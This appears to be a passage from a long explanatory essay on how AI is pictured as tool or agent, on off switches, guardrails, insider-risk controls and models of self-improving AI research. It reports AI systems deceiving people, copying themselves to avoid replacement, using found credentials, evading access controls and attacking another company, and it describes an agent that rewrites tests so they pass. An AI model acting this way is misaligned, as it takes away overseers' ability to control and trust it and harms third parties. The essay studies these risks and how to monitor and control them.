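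One weakness of the method is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. A system that passes all its tests might be aiming to write good software, to pass tests or to please whoever reads the results, and these aims lead to different actions when the tests are flawed. The method also assumes a fairly rational system, but language models can give different answers after trivial changes in wording. In those cases, an account based on training data may predict the answers better.

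"Agent" also suggests three things that the intentional stance doesn't establish:

- **Consciousness.** A system can pursue a goal without feeling anything.
- **Moral status.** A newborn baby matters morally without being able to carry out a plan, so the ability to plan is not what gives it that status.
- **Legal personhood.** A limited company can own property and be a defendant without having a mind. Legislators grant this status because it is convenient.

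The Institute for Law & AI accordingly lists "agent", "moral patient" (something whose welfare matters) and "legal entity" as separate analogies. Dennett held that anything whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs, but a security engineer can use the strategy without accepting that. Dennett didn't treat his view as a reason to welcome machines into human society either, and in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic* he called for a ban on AI systems that pass as people.

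### Critics who see human drives projected onto software

Other critics say that people see a will to survive in language models because they put it there themselves. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* checks two popular stories against the records of the experiments behind them. In Harari's version of the first, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind. According to the records, the researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied a TaskRabbit account and a false name, and dealt with the website on its behalf. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight.

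In the second story, a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that the system "really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay traces this kind of behaviour to a test by Apollo Research, which instructed the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. Hinton told the magazine that his remarks came from a different document, published by Anthropic about its Claude 4 models.

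Hinton also makes an argument that does not rely on either story. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, so it will acquire the goal of survival without anyone supplying it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, replies that intelligence doesn't work like this, since a person fetching a cup of coffee does not first gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them.

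Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, makes a deeper objection. In his "enactive" approach, a living thing has real aims because it must constantly maintain itself or fall apart, so things are good or bad for it. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. On this view, self-preservation could never be a subgoal, because a system that truly cared would put its own existence before anyone's task. Di Paolo jokes that a truly autonomous robot would refuse to go to Mars and tell its owner to go instead. Birhane and McGann (2024) apply the same approach to language, arguing that impressive claims about language models wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing that data can capture.

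These critics make a good case against a built-in will to live, and the incidents of July 2026 don't refute it, since investigators found that the agents were trying to pass a test. But the essay goes too far in concluding that there is no reason to fear AIs deceiving people to avoid shutdown unless somebody tells them to. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or collect credentials for one another. A system can get round an obstacle simply to complete its task, and shutdown can be such an obstacle. This is enough to support Hinton's argument, although he describes it in terms of wanting to survive. Mitchell's coffee example shows that the behaviour is not inevitable, but she accepts that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is only playing a role.

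### Building tools instead of agents

"AI is a tool" is a description of existing systems, whereas "Build tools, not agents" is a proposal about which systems people should make. The proposal only makes sense if AI could be something other than a tool.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out an early version of the distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a criticism of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool presents it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation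 from what the system does with the result, they can choose to have it present the action rather than carry it out.

Users can easily turn a tool into an agent. If a chatbot suggests computer commands, a user can write a few lines of code that run each command and send the result back to the chatbot. A tool can also give advice that its user cannot evaluate. A driver can see that a suggested route goes into a lake, but a manager who receives a 4,000-step plan for reorganising a power grid may approve it without checking it.

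The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents. A person who must approve every step slows the system down, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. A system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will also improve faster than one that passively receives information. Even a developer who wants a good adviser therefore has a reason to build an agent.

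Eric Drexler proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services, and saw no need for a single system with broad goals. A service may act as an agent, but only on a bounded task with limited time and resources. This answers part of Gwern's economic argument, because a customer can use a fast agent without giving it open-ended aims.

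In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues returned to a stricter separation between tool and agent. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system has no goals in the world. They suggest using it for research and as a check on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and software blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

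The threshold has to take account of how much an agent does. Suppose that the check blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and that an agent takes 10,000 actions, each just under that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

To keep the chance over the whole task at about 1 percent, the limit for each action would have to be about one in a million. The checker would also need to predict consequences about as well as the agent does, or the agent could find harmful plans that the checker rates as safe.

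By 2026, developers had mostly built agents, as Gwern predicted. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows that companies will not choose non-agentic designs just because someone has pointed out the danger of agents. Such designs might still work, since few developers have seriously tried to build them at the same scale. There may also be demand for tamer systems. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* reports that Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability.

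The July attack also poses a problem for Drexler's proposal. Each of OpenAI's agents had a narrow task, but this did not limit their behaviour once they could combine their efforts, and hundreds of them joined the same attack. Bengio's checker looks more useful than a complete replacement for agents, because people can add it to systems that companies already sell.

Some politicians want governments to choose between AI tools and agents. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls for AI that British citizens can use as tools and warns that the leading companies are building ever more autonomous systems instead. Such a law would need to cover how people connect a model to other software as well as how a company trains it. Otherwise, people could get round it with the few lines of code that turn an adviser into an agent.

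### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a broader case for treating AI as a tool in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to mean that AI would spread through the economy over decades, because organisations need time to change how they work, and that people could remain in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still considered AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

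Their account of control is more practical than the word "tool" suggests. They argue that training alone cannot make a model safe, because harm depends on circumstances that are missing from the model's input. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Protection therefore has to come largely from outside the model. They point to methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that cut off a malfunctioning system, and the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires.

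The 2026 incidents partly support the case for outside controls. Ordinary checks on network connections would have prevented Anthropic's four cases. But OpenAI had access controls, and its agents defeated them. Anyone relying on outside controls therefore has to assume that the system may actively test them, which is closer to treating it as an agent than as a faulty machine.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where software can check the answer and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that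 this leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

This position is reasonable, and its emphasis on resilience makes sense whichever metaphor is right, because better-protected hospitals and banks are safer from both criminals and stray agents. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through adoption. Hugging Face did not have to buy or use OpenAI's agents to become their target. A prediction about how quickly offices will reorganise is also a poor guide to what a few thousand agents in one laboratory can do in a weekend.

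### Guardrails, off switches and insiders

Policy language often mixes the tool and agent views. The head of MI5, Britain's security service, warned of "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (quoted in a House of Lords debate, Parallel Parliament, 2026). "Evade" suggests an agent with a purpose, but the usual remedies are modelled on those for machines.

A guardrail on a mountain road stops a car that has already left its lane, and works without the driver's help. In AI, the word can mean a software limit, such as Bengio's check, or a rule for companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" on which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on 30 November 2026. The first, and the only one about how a system behaves, is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell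 when it is going wrong and step in. The others are that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check their work, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good.

To comply with the guardrail, a developer would have to train a model to follow its users' intentions, watch it for failures and be able to interrupt it. AISI had just told Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to Faisal. AISI also said current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers can work on detection and interruption now, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will follow its users' intentions. The guardrail does not specify how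 often a model may fail, or whether a company must withdraw one that does. AISI is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, and these may answer some of those questions.

Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". To meet it, a developer would at least have to show that people can direct, correct and stop each system. But the principle doesn't specify which humans should have control. The user, the company that deploys a system, its developer and the government may want different things, and a system that obeys a criminal is still under human control. The principle also doesn't specify how much control is enough. A clerk who approves 500 of an agent's decisions an hour is formally in charge of them, but has only about seven seconds to review each one.

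Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. A developer would need to be able to stop every running copy, cancel the model's passwords and end any programs it had started elsewhere, and would need to rehearse these steps. The phrase leaves open who is authorised, when they should act and what happens to unfinished work. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their tests in June but decided not to. The brake also has to be used quickly, because it can't recall a message that has already arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

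Agent thinking raises a further question, which is whether the system will let people use the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses this with a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot is unsure of U, the action's value to the person. If the person always permits good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives:

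E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 6, because the person blocks the action if it is bad. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The result suggests building systems that remain unsure what people want, but it applies to an ideal decision-maker, and developers do not train language models to calculate this way.

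Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft for the company's own models, aims to keep humans in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

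These rules treat a model as an agent because they assume it can obey them. The developer would have to train the model to obey, then test whether it does so when obeying conflicts with its task, for example by ordering a shutdown just before it finishes a long job. The ban on resisting shutdown does not specify how many such tests a model must pass. The ban on hidden reasoning is harder to enforce. Nadella says nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful, so a clean written record may not show what produced the behaviour.

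Nadella also compares AI models to company insiders. According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), he doesn't think models are malicious, but he believes anything capable with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage insiders by verifying their identity, limiting what they can reach and recording what they do. For AI, a company would have to put these controls outside the model, keep tamper-proof records and never let a model check its own work. In Sydney in November, Nadella said every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) gives an example from banking, where a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account because being able to do something doesn't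 mean being allowed to do it.

The comparison with insiders is more useful than "guardrails" because it leads to a list of tasks for engineers. It also combines the tool and agent views, by expecting purposeful behaviour from the model while leaving authority with people. But much of what keeps employees honest doesn't apply to AI. An AI agent doesn't fear dismissal or prison, and 1,000 copies of a model can all have the same flaw, unlike 1,000 employees.

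The phrase "insider risk" also leaves open how a model's maker and the company using it should divide the work. Nadella says a maker's assurances do not relieve the user of responsibility. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which is part of its customer contracts, requires customers to put strong technical controls on their applications, including those that act autonomously. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the company's internal standard now separates the duties of developers from those of deployers. A customer can limit what a model can access, but only the developer can retrain it. Microsoft also sells identity and security software, so it has a commercial interest in advising customers to use more of it around models.

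### A week-long software task

Suppose a company selling concert tickets gives an AI agent a week to replace its payment software. The agent can edit the code, install other software and run commands on a test server. The company tells it to make all 2,000 automated tests pass by Friday.

| | Tool thinking | Agent thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Check the settings, limit access, make backups, name an engineer who answers for the result | State what is forbidden as well as the goal, let the agent stop and report an impossible task, keep some tests hidden |
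| During the week | Record commands, set alerts for crashes and unusual costs | Use a separate monitor to look for attempts to get round limits, restrict contact with other agents |
| Before release | Run the tests, review the code, try it on a few customers | Check whether the agent altered the tests or wrote code that recognises them |
| Problems it may miss | Tests passed by cheating, passwords found and used, a new route after a blocked one | A mistaken instruction, a backup that doesn't work, a manager who granted too much access |

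Suppose 40 refund tests fail because an AI agent has no password for the bank's practice system. An engineer who thinks of the agent only as a tool expects the tests to keep failing until somebody supplies the password. The next day they pass, because the agent has found an old password in a colleague's files and used it. The engineer deletes the file and considers the problem solved, but the agent may next rewrite the tests so that they no longer contact the bank. An engineer who thinks of the agent as trying to make the tests pass would look for that change first, and would have told the agent at the start that it could leave the 40 tests unfinished.

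Thinking of an AI as an agent can also mislead. Suppose 300 customers' saved cards disappear from a test server, and an engineer spends the morning reading the agent's reasoning for signs of sabotage. The cause is the company's own instructions, which told the agent to delete "old" records without defining "old". A routine check of the instructions would have caught the mistake.

The engineer could in principle approve every command, as Karnofsky's tool would require. If the agent runs 6,000 commands and each takes 30 seconds to read, approval takes 50 hours, longer than the engineer's working week. If the engineer approves only the 20 steps that nobody can reverse, such as connecting to real bank accounts, and spends ten minutes on each, approval takes less than three and a half hours. The engineer then has to rely on limited access, hidden tests and the separate monitor for the other 5,980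 commands.

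## Explosion, takeoff and feedback as pictures of self-improving AI

An engineer supervising one AI agent for a week has time to decide which steps to check. That time could run short if AI systems do the research that produces their successors and each generation arrives sooner than the last. People have called this possibility an explosion, a takeoff, a chain reaction, a tipping point and a feedback loop. These metaphors differ most in how much opportunity they seem to leave for people to act.

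### Where the images come from

I. J. Good used the image of an explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), before his famous 1965 passage on the "intelligence explosion". He wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

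Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage as far as its claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so people who repeat only the first part leave out his warning about control.

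Good's argument also has a gap. It shows that a very capable machine could design a better one, but an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. That might not happen if good ideas become harder to find.

"Takeoff" is a later term for the same process. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, defines it as the process by which an AI goes from some threshold, often human-level ability, to being capable of controlling the fate of civilisation. A "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades, perhaps because the system has to wait for real-world results. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes the abrupt kind, in which an AI acquires a lot of computing power and uses it to search for better designs for itself.

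Writers disagree about what counts as a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" for growth that starts gradually but accelerates until it is very fast. Two people can therefore agree that takeoff will be slow and still disagree about whether a legislature would have time to respond.

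Bostrom argued that the speed of takeoff equals the effort going into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of his book, summarises his argument that effort will probably rise during takeoff and recalcitrance will probably fall, so a fast or medium takeoff seems likely. The discussion disputes this. Because the equation is true by definition, the conclusion depends on the claim that recalcitrance will fall, and in many fields researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

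| Image | Speed | Warning | Point of no return | Chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Almost instant | Little or none | Ignition | Only beforehand |
| Takeoff | Builds up along a runway | The length of the runway | The speed beyond which a pilot cannot safely stop | Stop before that speed, steer after it |
| Chain reaction | Anything from slow to instant | Good, with the right instruments | None while the rods still work | Insert the rods while growth is slow |
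| Tipping point | Slow, then sudden | Easy to miss | The moment of tipping | A small push before, a huge one after |
| Feedback loop | Depends on the strength of the loop | Visible in each round | None | Weaken any link, in any round |

"Takeoff" is more reassuring than it may seem, because an aircraft has a pilot and eventually levels off. Andy Burnham used the phrase "tipping point" in November 2026 when he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That phrase suggests that one date matters more than all the others.

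Hou and colleagues tested human-like verbs, and the research on blame tested labels such as "robot", so their results provide little evidence about the effects of these images. To test those effects, researchers could show everyone the same graph of AI progress with one of three captions, "explosion", "takeoff" or "feedback loop", then ask how much warning they expect and whether they prefer a ban, regular measurement or limits on computing power.

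### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is

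N = N₀ × kⁿ

A small difference in *k* determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. After 100 generations, the number of neutrons is about 2.7 times what it was at the start if *k* = 1.01, and about 0.37 times if *k* = 0.99.

Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then settled. Before the last step, Fermi predicted that the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reaction down. Those 14 doublings raised the level roughly 16,000-fold, and the reaction stayed under control throughout.

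The pile's reaction grew slowly mainly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and less because its *k* was only 1.0006. Without the delayed neutrons, *k* would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, Yudkowsky writes, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a bomb, *k* might be about 2.3. The word "explosion" describes only the bomb, although the same physics can also produce a power station.

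For AI, this separates two questions that "explosion" combines: whether each round of research produces enough improvement to sustain the next, and how long a round takes. A training run that lasts for months, or a chip factory that takes years to build, slows the feedback as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. Yudkowsky's explosive case is an AI that can improve itself without waiting for new factories.

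A reaction in the pile can also be large without sustaining itself. If *k* is below 1 and an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, each supplied neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, or 10 when *k* = 0.9. Human researchers are an outside source for AI research, so AI could multiply their output tenfold while still depending on them, and a large speed-up would not prove that the research could continue without them.

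Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon runs out.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI adds to the steady growth that the world economy already has, and people have some time to react.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** AI can reinvest its gains in faster processing and better designs for its own thinking, which human inventors have never been able to do with their brains.

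He says he does not intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and he points out two important differences. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict what the final pull of the rod would do, but nobody understands AI research that well. Uranium bricks also do not push the rod back out, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal may look for a way round a limit, as OpenAI's agents did when the company blocked their first route to the internet.

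### A literal model of the feedback loop

A simple growth model does without neutrons. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and let *R* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent *r* describes the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles the software level; if *r* is lower, it achieves less. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power is fixed. Better software does research proportionally faster, so for some constant *c*,

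dR/dt = c × S

Doubling *S* requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing that research is now twice as good. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. That is about 11 percent less time at r = 1.2, the same time at r = 1, and about 35 percent more at r = 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

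| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53.5 years |

The first row does not look like an explosion at the start. Each doubling takes only a few weeks less than the one before, and someone who saw only the first two might easily miss the trend. Yet if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the process down.

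The dividing line is r = 1, which describes the returns to research rather than a level of ability or a date. Nobody can determine r from a single model's test scores.

A value of r below 1 isn't necessarily safe either, because the starting speed also matters. If the first doubling took one month instead of a year, software would improve 32-fold in under ten months even at r = 0.7. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) likewise expects that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

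### What the model leaves out

Its biggest omission is experiments. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and better software may not replace it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here labour includes work by both people and AI, and computing power means the part used for research. If computing power stays fixed, doubling labour raises the pace of research by only 46 percent. In the growth model, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 22 percent longer than the one before, instead of 11 percent less time. Research would keep accelerating only if *r* were above about 1.8.

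The original model may also count some gains from larger computers as gains from better ideas. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from methods that help more as developers use more computing power. With fixed computing power, an automated laboratory might find far fewer efficiency gains than the past trend suggests.

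Other omissions could change the result in either direction. Companies keep buying chips, which would speed up research. People still do some of the work, so AI's improvement does not yet feed fully into research. *r* could also fall as software approaches some limit.

Estimating *r* is difficult because software progress is hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten. An *r* calculated from such figures is therefore uncertain by much more than the difference between 0.7 and 1.2.

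### What OpenAI's loss data show

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, provides some of the best evidence on the pace of progress. The paper reports the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

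Two days later, METR published a calculation based on these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It used 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell as much in six months after February 2026 as in three and a half years before it.

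This is strong evidence that pretraining at OpenAI sped up, though the measurement may be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the graph may not correct for a change in how models divide text into pieces, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible.

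The cause is much less clear. AI may have helped researchers find better training methods, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used the computing power it had built up meanwhile. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw claims only that other explanations have to be better than this one, not that it is certainly right.

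Mowshowitz's reading of the graph fits this account. Pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. If the company had neglected pretraining, some of the sudden improvement came from catching up.

Readers also can't tell from the curve's shape how it will continue. METR fitted two straight lines, one before February 2026 and a steeper one after it. A one-time improvement would produce such a bend, while a self-reinforcing process would make the line keep getting steeper, and a few months of data cannot distinguish the two. Even continued steepening could result from rising spending on chips.

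### Is AI speeding up its own research?

METR studied this question more directly at Anthropic. According to Davidson's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's progress had sped up roughly twofold, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason. METR had access to internal evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the guess.

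Tadepalli reads METR as attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and argues that this share is too high. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share to less than half. The two figures partly measure different things, since AI may be the reason the company bought the extra computing power. The distinction still matters to regulators because governments can limit chips more easily than good ideas.

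The writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. On an index that combines many capability tests, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the effect of adopting the same training method later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, since AI agents were not good enough then.

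Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is evidence that the training method contributed to the first jump, but it does not show what caused the second.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links and asks how much METR's findings should change a person's view of each:

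| Link | Davidson's view after the METR assessment |
|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Slightly stronger; a shortage of computing power could still limit it |
| More research effort produces better AI | A bit stronger |

He concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but that "it could still go either way." Using the evidence this way is better than looking for a single sign of an explosion, because one weak step can hold back the whole loop.

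Evidence about the first link varies with the measure. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that AI coding agents more than doubled researchers' productivity. The difference between the two figures suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks code alongside other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run.

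*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from test scores implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those it was completing at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google, with 80 percent success in each case. Part of the gap may arise because tests and office work involve different kinds of task. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

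### Faster research and faster effects

Even if AI improved itself rapidly, hospitals and courts would not change at the same speed. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, and they give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want people to ask how trials could become faster, instead of assuming either that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that it can't be removed.

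They also doubt the usual evidence for recursive self-improvement, because most of it comes from tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is necessary because a result like this can soon go out of date.

Their view is a good corrective to "explosion", which suggests that everything nearby changes at once. But a company can advance its internal research before hospitals adopt the technology, and the people who would have to notice and intervene first work at that company or regulate it.

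### What each image suggests doing

Someone who pictures an explosion or a tipping point will look for a line that nobody should cross. Pachocki proposes a more gradual version, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This resembles how Fermi pulled the rod out in steps, checking the instruments each time. But Fermi could predict the effect of the next step, whereas nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given loss.

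Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that lacks human oversight but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its loss limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better training methods.

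The image of a feedback loop supports continuous measurement. Regulators would track how quickly each round of improvement follows the one before, how much research AI does and whether monitoring keeps up. Lorica recommends watching the last two at least as closely as model performance. Measurement could show whether progress is still accelerating, which a single threshold cannot. But it prevents nothing unless people have agreed beforehand which results would make companies slow down. Anthropic's redactions show that outsiders may not see the most useful figures.

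The chain-reaction metaphor suggests controlling AI's inputs, such as chips, because control rods work by absorbing neutrons. It may also make some institutions seem like natural models. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas observes that comparing a proposed AI body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or to the physics laboratory CERN brings in assumptions about which problems need global governance. Unlike uranium, AI software is neither scarce nor easy to detect, though large collections of chips come closer to being both.

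Tadepalli favours limits on the computing power that companies use for research. In his formula, halving that computing power while keeping labour unchanged would slow research by about 27 percent. The cut would allow more time whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2, so a government could act without knowing the value. A limit that covered only the final training of large models would miss the experiments through which AI improves its own design.
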